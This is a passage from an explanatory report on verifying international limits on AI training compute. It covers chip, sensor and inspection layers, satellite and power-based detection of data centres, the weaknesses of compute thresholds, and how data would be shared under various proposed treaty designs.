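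If all four claims are true, no large violation can have taken place. This method accounts for compute the way inspectors account for uranium. Baker and colleagues decided against accounting for electricity instead because it has too many other uses. Shavit's re-running deals with the first claim, while checking the fourth depends largely on tracking chips from the factory. A cheat will pick whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest check. Small violations could also add up across several claims, so the paper suggests setting the limit for each claim at half the overall limit.

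The paper then describes six layers, each of which could in principle support all four claims without the others:

- **Security features in the chips.** The chip signs a record of what it ran. Inspectors get the clearest view this way, but only if nobody can tamper with the chip.
- **Network taps.** Devices on the cables record a sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with the declared job.
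- **Sensors.** Meters measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and inspectors re-run parts of the declared work.
- **Whistleblower programmes.** Employees get a safe way to report a false declaration, perhaps with a reward.
- **Interviews.** Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions.
- **National intelligence.** States use spies and intercepted communications.

Overlapping layers help because security hardware has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and AI chipmakers rarely have leading outside laboratories attack their designs before release. A flaw in a chip is hard to fix after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and taps avoid that problem because engineers could attach them to existing chips and design them for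 security alone. But for taps to capture all the traffic between chips, their makers would have to redesign the chip companies' network hardware.

The human layers need no new technology. Developers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not counting the people who built and maintain the data centres. If inspectors could confidentially show some of these people the declaration, an engineer who had worked with 40,000 chips would notice that the company had declared 23,000. A determined state might still rely on a small, well-vetted group and watch it closely. There will also be fewer potential witnesses if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

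### One run under the sensor layer

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 23,000 H100s at a site that holds 25,000. The chips run at half their peak speed for 100 days, and the finished model has a trillion parameters. These figures are illustrative, but the steps follow the sensor layer described by Baker and colleagues, with Shavit's hashes added so that later changes to the record can be detected.

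1. The developer submits its code. Random numbers that it can't choose determine the model's starting values and the order of the training data, so it can't write a training history to fit a model it already has.
2. Every hour the training program saves a checkpoint, which makes 2,400 in all. Each one takes up two terabytes, and several times that with the extra numbers that allow training to resume. The developer keeps the files and gives the inspectors a hash of each.
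3. Meters at the racks record power use throughout.
4. After the run, the inspectors choose 24 of the hours at random. The developer takes the checkpoints and data for those hours to a trusted cluster. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers there, while the developer's side controls what leaves the building. The cluster repeats each hour of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware is not perfectly repeatable, so the inspectors have to accept small differences.
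5. On the same cluster, the inspectors test whether the model follows the agreement, for example by measuring how much it could help someone build a weapon. Only a short verdict leaves the room.
6. The inspectors add up the chip time at the site and compare it with the declared jobs and the meter readings.

The fourth step takes 1% of the original computing, or 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for 23 days. If the developer had fabricated a tenth of the hours, the inspectors would have a 92% chance of sampling at least one of them. If it had fabricated 1% of the hours, the chance would be only 21%. To raise it to 95%, the inspectors would have to repeat about 300 hours, which would take the same chips more than nine months. More frequent checkpoints would shorten each sample but require more storage.

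A record that is false at only a few points would usually pass, so Baker and colleagues add tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment. For example, a genuine checkpoint fits the data it was trained on most recently better than older data. In 2023 experiments by Choi and colleagues, tests like this caught several kinds of forgery. The tests rely on observed patterns, though, and nobody has proved that they would catch every new kind of forgery.

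In the last step, the inspectors look for work that the developer didn't declare. The site had 60 million chip-hours available, and the declared run used 55.2 million. The other 2,000 chips could have done nearly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the remaining 4.8 million chip-hours, so the developer has to declare what they did too. If those chips were answering customers' questions, the inspectors could rerun a random sample of the answers. If the chips were simulating the weather, the inspectors could rerun parts of the simulation.

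The meters are supposed to show whether the declared jobs fully explain how busy the chips were. A job that ran more slowly or used more power than it should have would be a sign of hidden work. But power use is a poor guide to useful computing, because chips reach anything from under 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job and the quality of the programming. A 2% error in the inspectors' estimate for this run would amount to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which hardly matters for a threshold of 10²⁶ but could conceal two runs at the level MIRI would ban. Baker and colleagues accept that the sensor and tap layers suit agreements in which a small undeclared share of compute is not a major concern. That limits these layers to high thresholds, or to the early years of an agreement, before algorithms improve too much.

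### The Oxford architecture

Large declared sites are the easier case. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, design for a harder one. Their report, led from the University of Oxford, makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors must cover small sites as well as large ones.
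- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of compute may soon produce a much more capable model.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

These assumptions rule out several easier solutions. Monitoring only the largest sites would not work under the first assumption, and relying on inspectors to read code would not work under the last two. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspectors must be able to confirm, without seeing a computation, that it followed the rules.

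The report proposes two ways to do this. One uses confidential computing, a security feature already in some leading AI chips. It lets two parties run a program on their combined data without seeing each other's data, and the chip signs a statement of which program ran. The other uses what the report calls narrow-purpose verification hardware, simple devices with one job. Engineers would place them in the network equipment between the chips, where they would record a cryptographic commitment for all the traffic. Like Shavit's hash, a commitment reveals nothing about the data, but a mismatch would show if the developer later presented different data.

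The devices are deliberately simple so that rival states could trust them. A modern AI chip is too complicated for anyone to examine its whole structure without destroying it, and its makers guard the design. Rival states could build a simple device together in an older chip factory, or test it afterwards.

Both approaches end in what Harack and colleagues call a neutral, mutually verified data centre, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The developer brings the real data, including its code and model, and the computers there check that it matches the earlier commitments. They then run the inspecting state's secret tests and report only the result. If everything works, the monitoring body has a list of commitments and a series of results. MIRI's agency, by contrast, would hold the training code of every declared run.

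The parties would also have to make sure that no other equipment was running inside the developer's data centre. Inspectors would examine the building intensively at the start, then return whenever the owner changed the hardware and occasionally at other times. Sensors at the doors and around the racks would monitor for tampering. The inspectors would have to choose their readings carefully, because someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can steal data from it, even when confidential computing is on. Totals over longer periods don't carry the same risk and still help to estimate how much computing was done.

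The neutral data centre is the weak point of the plan. It would receive every member's most valuable models and most secret computations, so intelligence services would want to break into it. Harack and colleagues cite RAND's finding that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable attackers. They hope that joint design, public scrutiny and large rewards for finding flaws would make up for this, but they say that a realistic plan for such a building still needs research. They make pessimistic assumptions about technology and secrecy, but they also assume that the main states will want the system to succeed.

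Scher and Thiergart's catalogue describes a related device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). This is a secure processor next to an AI chip, in a casing that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or decide which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. Like the Oxford devices, it could be added to chips already in use.

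### How ready the methods are

Most of these methods are still only proposals. The right-hand column of the table gives the ratings from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which grades 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, needing research, or speculative.

| Method | What its proponents say | April 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Possible at once, given access (Scher and Thiergart) | Deployable now |
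| Telling training from other work by power and network use | Difficult against a state that cheats (Scher and Thiergart); too coarse to settle any of the four claims (Baker and colleagues) | Deployable now with a cooperative cloud company, near-term against a cheat |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Probably possible with minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |
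| Re-running samples of declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, "a tall order" (Scher and Thiergart) | Needs research |
| Confidential computing | Could spread quickly, since some chips have it (Harack and colleagues); current versions probably hackable (Baker and colleagues) | Needs research for this use |
| Secure processors or network devices added to existing chips | One version of FlexHEG ready for testing fairly soon (Scher and Thiergart); many open questions about network devices (Harack and colleagues) | Needs research |
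| Counting operations inside the chip | Not rated separately | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready, but of uncertain effect (Baker and colleagues) | Not rated |

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester assigned the survey's grades from published work, without testing anything or asking a panel of experts. He chose the lower grade where sources disagreed. The columns are also less independent than they look, because Scher and Miles Brundage both co-wrote the Oxford report, and Brundage also worked on the RAND paper. Their agreement that verification is feasible after a few years of work is therefore closer to one informed opinion than to three.

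In one of the survey's more encouraging results, software trained on records from a computing centre at MIT identified AI training correctly 95% of the time, across ten types of model. But nobody was trying to fool it, and no systematic test has shown how it would perform if someone were.

Confidential computing faces a more basic obstacle. According to Ansari, the versions on current AI chips do not yet support jobs that use several chips at once, although Nvidia has said that a later generation would. The example run above used 23,000 chips. For now, the feature is more useful for testing a finished model than for verifying its training. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. Such tests address the second of the four claims, whether a known model follows the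 rules, but do not show whether the developer declared its training honestly.

Counting operations is further along in one respect, because the H100 already has counters for them. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. According to one design, a purpose-built meter would take up less than 1% of the chip, but nobody had manufactured that design or a FlexHEG by the time of the survey. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty most needs are generally the least mature, with physical inspection as the main exception.

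A lack of funding is part of the reason. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the problems they list were getting little or no attention. They knew of $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and announcements of another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware. For scale, $10 million would buy about 330 H100s. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, and nobody has yet made an effort on that scale.

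Scher and Thiergart are hopeful for a different reason. They argue that access can often substitute for technology, so governments with enough political will could start with inspectors, cameras and staff interviews. These methods would be ready sooner than the Oxford system but would require governments to reveal more, so states with secrets will like them least.

### Training compute as a proxy

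Even a perfectly verified FLOP count would not settle how dangerous a model is, and the link between the two weakens in several ways.

Better algorithms already make a fixed threshold less effective, and Belfield expects regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it continues to affect only a few of the largest systems. A model with abilities that worried regulators one year could then go unnoticed a few years later. Lowering the threshold instead, as MIRI's treaty and the Pause Button allow, brings more and more ordinary work under supervision. Baker and colleagues don't believe any regime can permanently prevent a particular ability from spreading. They would use verification to make sure governments understand the newest models, and can prepare defences, before everyone else can build models like them. This goal is more modest than MIRI's and probably more achievable.

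Developers can also improve a model's answers without further training by letting it reason at length before it replies, or by having it produce many answers and selecting the best. This takes a lot of computing, all of it after the training run that the developer declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

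This objection is a particular problem for methods that try to separate training from the use of finished models. The bandwidth limits in *Article VII* are meant to block training and permit everything that customers do with a model. If much of a model's power comes from the computing it uses while answering, the limits would not restrict that part. Baker and colleagues' framework handles this better because it also covers large-scale use, and inspectors could repeat samples of a model's answers as well as its training. But this means storing what users asked, and small-scale use of a powerful model would fall below the framework's threshold. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. Their most promising idea is to secure a model so well that it can't leave its data centre, and then watch the data centre closely.

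Two more gaps arise when developers build on existing models. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a large one and acquires much of its ability with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, point out that a company could train the large model above a threshold, never release it, and sell only the small one. This would get around a rule about released products, but it is less of a threat to a treaty that covers training, because the company would have to declare the large model. Large models that were public before the treaty would still be available for distillation, though, because requiring declarations would not remove them from circulation.

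The other gap is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a specific purpose. It typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, although the reinforcement learning that developers now add to their largest models can use far more. For a model at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% is 10²² FLOP, the threshold for reporting. A developer could therefore train the largest lawful model under supervision and then fine-tune it for something dangerous without telling anyone. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training in *Article IV* would stop only the largest attempts.

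A defender of these designs could reply that FLOP only determines which runs need scrutiny, and that inspectors would judge the model by testing it. Under Article IV, the agency's power to pause a run depends on what the model can do or how it behaves. Belfield would also have regulators use independent tests to decide whether a model can be released. A compute threshold used this way can be fairly crude, as long as it catches the models worth testing.

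It will still miss small models. Ansari cites Puri, who finds that models well below the usual thresholds can pose significant safety risks. Puri also warns against simply lowering the thresholds, because that would disrupt much harmless university research and commercial work.

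## Could large training runs be detected from outside, as nuclear tests are?

The test-ban network can detect a nuclear test without help from the state that carries it out, because the shock from an underground explosion crosses borders. Some designs for monitoring AI are meant to work similarly, especially the Uppsala proposal, which includes a network for watching power grids, chip exports and cloud use. Whether this could work depends on what detectable signs a training run produces and who can observe them.

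### What the nuclear network can detect

According to CTBTO (2026), the International Monitoring System (IMS) can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Robert Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary, said in April 2026 that confidence falls sharply below that level, the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported. The US National Academy of Sciences gives a lower figure of 100 tons, which is consistent with this because it is the size at which a country testing in secret can be fairly sure of escaping detection. Between 100 and 500 tons, neither the organisation nor the country can be confident of the outcome.

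The stations also pick up much smaller events. On 22 June 2020 they recorded two, 12 seconds apart, in western China, more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. These events later figured in allegations of a secret Chinese test. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Tokyo think tank JIIA, gives an estimate of 3 to 15 tons by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR. The network had detected and located events far below its limit, but Floyd said that the data alone could not settle their cause.

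The limit is low enough for the treaty's main purpose. A state developing compact thermonuclear warheads would probably need several tests with yields of thousands of tons each, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium*. The network and states' own intelligence, which is more sensitive in some regions, would probably detect such tests even if the state tried to muffle them.

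### Ten ways to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, lists ten ways to discover a forbidden training run or data centre. It groups the methods by what the suspected state would have to agree to.

| Method | What it needs from the suspected state | How a cheat might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing, such as satellite images | Nothing | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
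| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Keep the staff small and secretive |
| Energy monitoring | Nothing | Mask the power use, or put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Nothing | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Nothing | Buy through shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Access | Hide hardware, falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Access | Hide production lines |
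| AI developer inspections | Access | Conceal code, or move the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Agreed rules for hardware | Alter the chip or fake its location |
| Reports from the chips themselves | Agreed rules for hardware | Change the firmware, or spread the run over many sites |

Wasil and his co-authors count the first five methods as national technical means, though these methods aren't independent in the way the test-ban stations are. Anyone can buy a satellite image, but an international body would have to persuade governments to share customs data, banks to share payment records, and grid companies to share electricity records.

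### Finding and measuring data centres

The best public evidence on what outsiders can see comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *Methodology* explains how staff find large AI data centres around the world and estimate their size. They often start with news reports, building permits or company announcements. For example, after a New York Times article alerted them to Amazon sites in Mississippi, they scanned images of Madison County until they found a large patch of cleared land. They recognised the buildings there as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

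Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, though in China a plain building often covers the substation. The cooling units also show the size of the site, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the units and fans, measure the fans, and use data on hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gives an estimate of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building implies almost exactly the same figure.

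Epoch's cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of other estimates, where these were available for comparison. That range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same estimates. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of the power used for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, although manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Misreading the equipment can cause much larger errors. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an implausible 1.5 gigawatts until the analysts realised that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

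Epoch estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The rest may not be hidden, since Epoch mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024 and prioritizes large ones. But the 45% isn't evidence that outsiders would find a deliberately hidden site, because most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments put permits online and companies like to announce their investments.

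China is a better test. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, judging by coloured streaks on some of the fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades are moving. Water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that it was still running the following March. By August 2026 Epoch estimated the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site by that measure.

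Part of the Horinger campus lacks the cooling that AI chips need, so an analyst can tell an AI building from an ordinary server hall, but not what the chips are computing. Even the type of chip is inferred from what Huawei had available at the time. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another large site in the region whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. In the United States, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* likewise labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the site's user as speculative.

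The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a professional image analyst who had worked on Epoch's project, is more cautious. It concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at a known site, but poorly suited to finding unknown sites or following their operation. The method works best for data centres above 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller ones may be in ordinary-looking office blocks or old industrial buildings.

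For a monitoring body, the most useful result in that report is that images can be used to check declarations. In April 2025 the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel didn't seem to be near completion until August. In Memphis, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site, where the company was supposed to have 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

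Infrared cameras might also show whether a data centre is active, since working chips give off more heat than idle ones. The satellite operator SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 metres in March 2026, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. Even a precise heat reading would show only that the chips were busy, not whether they were training a model.

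### The power draw of one run

A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 23,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 32 megawatts.

Epoch's overheads provide a check on that figure. An H100 alone uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and other computing equipment add to this. Epoch takes the server overhead of Nvidia chips from their data sheets, and for other servers it uses a combined factor of 1.74, based on a newer Nvidia system. Applying 1.74 to the H100 as a rough substitute, then Epoch's factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other building equipment, gives 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip. The site would therefore need a capacity of 34 to 39 megawatts. AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of capacity on average, which here would be 20 to 31 megawatts. Since training keeps chips busier than most work does,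 32 megawatts is a reasonable estimate, if slightly high.

At that rate the run uses about 77 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, the energy of some 66,000 tons of TNT, or more than four Hiroshima bombs. About every 18 hours, the building uses as much energy as a 500-ton explosion, the IMS's detection limit. But it releases that energy slowly, as warm air or water, so no signal reaches instruments in another country.

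The run also needs far less power than the largest sites. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824, all excluding cooling. The example run needs about 28 megawatts on the same basis, less than 3% of New Carlisle's figure. Colossus 2 has enough chips to finish the run in about two days.

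| Training run completed in 100 days | H100s at half speed | Power with cooling | Would satellite images reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 230 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,300 | 3 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 23,000 | 32 MW | Only if somebody already suspected the place |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 230,000 | 320 MW | Probably |

A site of 50 to 100 megawatts could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. This range is the closest thing to a detection limit for satellite images. It is 150 to 300 times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training, and it is also above Belfield's threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP. The nuclear monitoring network, by contrast, can detect explosions well below the size of the tests that matter most.

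The comparison makes satellite detection look better than it is. The CTBTO can state its limit with some confidence because it constantly practises on signals from earthquakes and quarry blasts, but nobody has measured how often analysts would find a 60-megawatt site that its owner was trying to hide. The satellite limit also applies to a single site, so an owner who splits the run among several sites can do more computing without any of them standing out.

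Detection will get harder as chips become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that compute per watt at the record sites doubles about every two years, so the building needed for a 10²⁶ run keeps shrinking. By Epoch's estimates, the Horinger site, which uses Huawei chips, needs 2.1 kilowatts of power for computing per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2. The example run would take 48 megawatts on Huawei's chips and 20 on Colossus 2's, before cooling, so a violator limited to Chinese chips would be easier to detect.

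### Electricity, trade, traffic and staff

An electricity meter shows a site's activity better than a satellite image does, because it measures the power the site uses, not just what its equipment could support. In the Memphis case, the local utility published how many megawatts it was supplying to Colossus. A utility in a closed country probably wouldn't publish this, but Wasil and his co-authors suggest that other states could get grid data through espionage. They point out that economists already check China's reported growth against its electricity use. A similar comparison might reveal a region using far more power than its known factories and data centres can explain.

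A month's meter readings would set a rough upper bound on how much computing a site had done, but they wouldn't distinguish training from answering customers' questions. Second-by-second readings might, because thousands of chips in a training run calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, which makes the power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. But an operator can smooth out this rhythm with batteries or by giving the chips pointless work during the pauses, and the software that recognised training in MIT's records wasn't tested against these methods.

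Chipmakers, dealers and customs offices hold trade records that show how much computing a country could do. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks buyers of American defence equipment before it approves a sale and sometimes after delivery. A similar programme for AI chips could find shipments that never reached the declared buyer. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the US government needs identity checks on customers, or something similar, to learn how buyers get round its existing rules. However, trade records contain almost no information about what buyers do with the chips.

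Internet traffic is a useful sign of a training run mainly when several distant sites train one model together and exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. Telecoms companies and intelligence agencies could notice this pattern, though encryption would hide the content and other heavy users, such as backup services, can look similar. When a developer trains a model in one building, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data over cables inside it, so a telecoms company sees nothing unusual. A data centre that serves customers has steady outside traffic, so a large site without any might be training a model, but it might also be simulating the weather or standing half empty.

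Procurement and hiring records are scattered among banks, suppliers, local governments and job sites. Permits are especially useful. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number and size of the generators, the owner and the building plans. Banks can report suspicious payments, as they do for money laundering. Job advertisements are the only public records of these likely to mention training, but they describe a company's plans, not what is running at a particular site.

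People who work on a project know much more about it than outside observers. Wasil and his co-authors suggest rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 after three whistleblowers exposed its misuse of customer funds, and the three received $83 million. An engineer in an authoritarian country would take a much greater risk, and might need a way to leave the country as well as money.

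Reporting on the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much outside monitoring depends on people with inside knowledge. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia, as part of a gigawatt-scale project. People familiar with the plans said that DeepSeek would use the chips to answer users' questions and had no current plans to train on them. Satellites will be able to track the construction and estimate the site's capacity, but their images would not show whether DeepSeek later used the chips for training.

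### How much could be independent

According to Harack and colleagues, states can already use satellites and intelligence to learn the broad shape of one another's computing and power infrastructure, but they can't reliably get detailed knowledge of the computations. Evidence from Epoch and the Federation of American Scientists supports both claims. It also indicates that states can detect a gigawatt campus in Texas or Inner Mongolia, but probably not a 32-megawatt hall in an old factory.

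An international body could therefore build an independent map of large sites fairly soon. It would need satellite images, permits, trade data and a team of analysts like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency already has for nuclear sites. Epoch's 45% roughly indicates how much a small organisation can cover with public sources. A body with its own satellite budget and customs records from the main chip-exporting countries could probably cover much more, including most sites above 100 megawatts.

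Information about what the chips are doing would have to come from declarations, inspections, monitoring devices or insiders. For sites below about 50 megawatts, even the list of buildings would depend mostly on owners and chip sellers. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, independent sensing could check whether the declared list of large data centres was complete, but it would contribute very little to enforcing MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both data centres and chips but relying mainly on chips, because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to find. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images and public sources as supplements to their six layers of verification.

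That is nearly the reverse of the test ban, which relies mainly on sensors and uses inspectors last. An AI body could still use its map as the CTBTO uses its bulletins, to decide where to ask questions. If the images showed a 170-megawatt AI site that no state had declared, the body would have a specific location to inspect, and often some time to act. At Horinger, the first building began operating about 20 months after the land was cleared. A cheat who moves 23,000 chips into an existing factory gives no such warning, and the best chance of finding them is through sales records or somebody who works there.

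## Who would see the data, and who would judge it?

Under the nuclear test-ban treaty (CTBT), the office in Vienna sends its readings to every member and leaves them to judge the evidence. Most designers of AI monitoring bodies would not share all the data with every member, and several would also have someone other than the members judge whether a country has hidden a data centre or lied about a training run.

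| Design | Who receives the data | Who decides that somebody broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| CTBT | Every member, raw readings included | The member states |
| Draft treaty (MIRI) | The agency; other members only after it finds a violation | The agency first, then a council of 15 by majority |
| Coalition agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, in full; others at their discretion | The United States and China, by consensus |
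| International AI Agency (Belfield) | The agency and national AI safety institutes | The agency monitors; exporting countries withhold chips |
| US-China reference case (Daley) | A secretariat that both states control, in narrow extracts | The two states, by a definition agreed beforehand |
| OHGOOD | Everyone, by default | National regulators, for false entries |
| Global AI Observatory | Governments, and the public through an annual report | Nobody; governments draw their own conclusions |

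### The rules in each design

Under Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty, the agency would hold the training code of every declared run and tell other governments nothing about a run unless it concluded that the run broke the treaty. It would then give all members enough information to judge the case themselves. Governments could therefore check an accusation but not a decision to clear a run. If the staff overlooked a violation, or a powerful country pressured them to ignore one, nobody outside the agency would see its file on the run.

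The Executive Council makes any formal finding. MIRI's treaty gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. According to the notes on MIRI's *Article XI*, the Council could also take its recommendations to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members would have the veto they lack in the agency. The notes say five days may be too long, and it almost certainly is for a large data centre, which could reach the treaty's ceiling in about a day.

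But a member doesn't have to wait for the Council. If it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, it may take protective actions itself as a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards. So a government could decide on its own to bomb a data centre without having seen any of the agency's records on that site's declared runs. Its evidence would have to come from its own satellites and spies, and few countries have many of either. The confidentiality rule and the right to act alone are hard to reconcile, and the drafters would probably have to change one of them.

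Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Other members have no such right. The council may show sensitive information to governments it invites to a discussion, and it must provide "appropriate" information when a member raises a concern.

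The two founders' council decides by consensus, and at first they are its only members, so neither could obtain a formal finding against the other, or even a challenge inspection, without the other's consent. In practice, the council could make formal findings only against third countries. Each founder could still refuse to approve the other's declared runs, but in a dispute about a hidden run, each government would have only the conclusions of its own intelligence service.

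Past treaties offer precedents for both of MIRI's texts. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* shows that the parties to bilateral treaties nearly always check each other. Its percentages imply that, in the 38 multilateral cases, the members did the checking in about 20, a body created by the treaty in ten and an existing outside organisation in eight. Challenge inspections are found mostly in multilateral institutions, so a two-member council that has to agree on them would be an unusual mix of bilateral and multilateral features. These figures cover only inspection, and the inspector isn't always the one who judges compliance.

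Belfield expects national AI safety institutes to share test results with their partners in confidence, and probably to publish them with some details removed. They would also exchange practical information, such as when a company plans to start training. If the agency ruled against a country, members would stop selling it advanced chips. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent such limits. Such a country would surely demand to see the evidence against it, so the agency would need a rule for handling such requests.

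Daley suggests that breaches of the definition the two governments agreed on beforehand should bring escalating consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. He also wants checks during training, because the owner may have copied a finished model by the time an inspector finds it.

The OHGOOD proposal considers four levels of access to its chip register. Each state might see only the chips on its own territory, or all members of a treaty might see everything. Outside organisations might apply for approval to see the data, as researchers do for medical records. Or the register might be public, which is the option the proposal would start with. It notes that the internet's numbering authority publishes blocks of addresses that belong to armed forces, and that the IAEA publishes the location of its members' reactors. OHGOOD would judge only whether entries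 are correct. In one version, manufacturers pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price, or $2,000 for a $40,000 chip, and the owner gets it back over five years unless a random check finds a false record.

The Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023) proposes a Global AI Observatory that would keep four registries, covering harmful incidents, new applications, the history of individual AI systems, and the origin of data, code and models. The observatory would leave judgment to other organisations in the framework, which would certify that systems meet standards. Companies could not certify their own systems. The observatory could share its data more freely than MIRI's agency because it would hold less information that anyone wants to keep secret.

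### Why compute data are harder to share

Data-centre records can reveal much more about a host country than seismic records do. A seismometer in Kazakhstan records earthquakes, quarry blasts and the occasional bomb test across a whole region but reveals almost nothing about the Kazakh army or economy, so a host country loses little by letting all the other members read its data. A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold may ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. According to Daley, the answers could also show which sites do military or intelligence work, where a country's bottlenecks are and how a leading AI company organises its most valuable process.

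He takes the explanation from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who checks will also see much of the plant's legitimate business. Large AI data centres are as conspicuous as silos, but the activity inside them is as mixed as in a biotechnology plant. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. Daley points out that arguments over biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure of those negotiations.

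Rivals have nevertheless exchanged sensitive data. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty of 1991, under which Washington and Moscow gave each other almost all the readings that their missiles transmitted during test flights, and the equipment needed to play them back. They also exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified annex. The two governments shared this data only with each other, and Scher and colleagues adopt the same arrangement. Daley doubts that the precedent will apply to AI. Some of those treaties depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has less reason to reveal how large its lead is.

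### How secrecy and doubt feed each other

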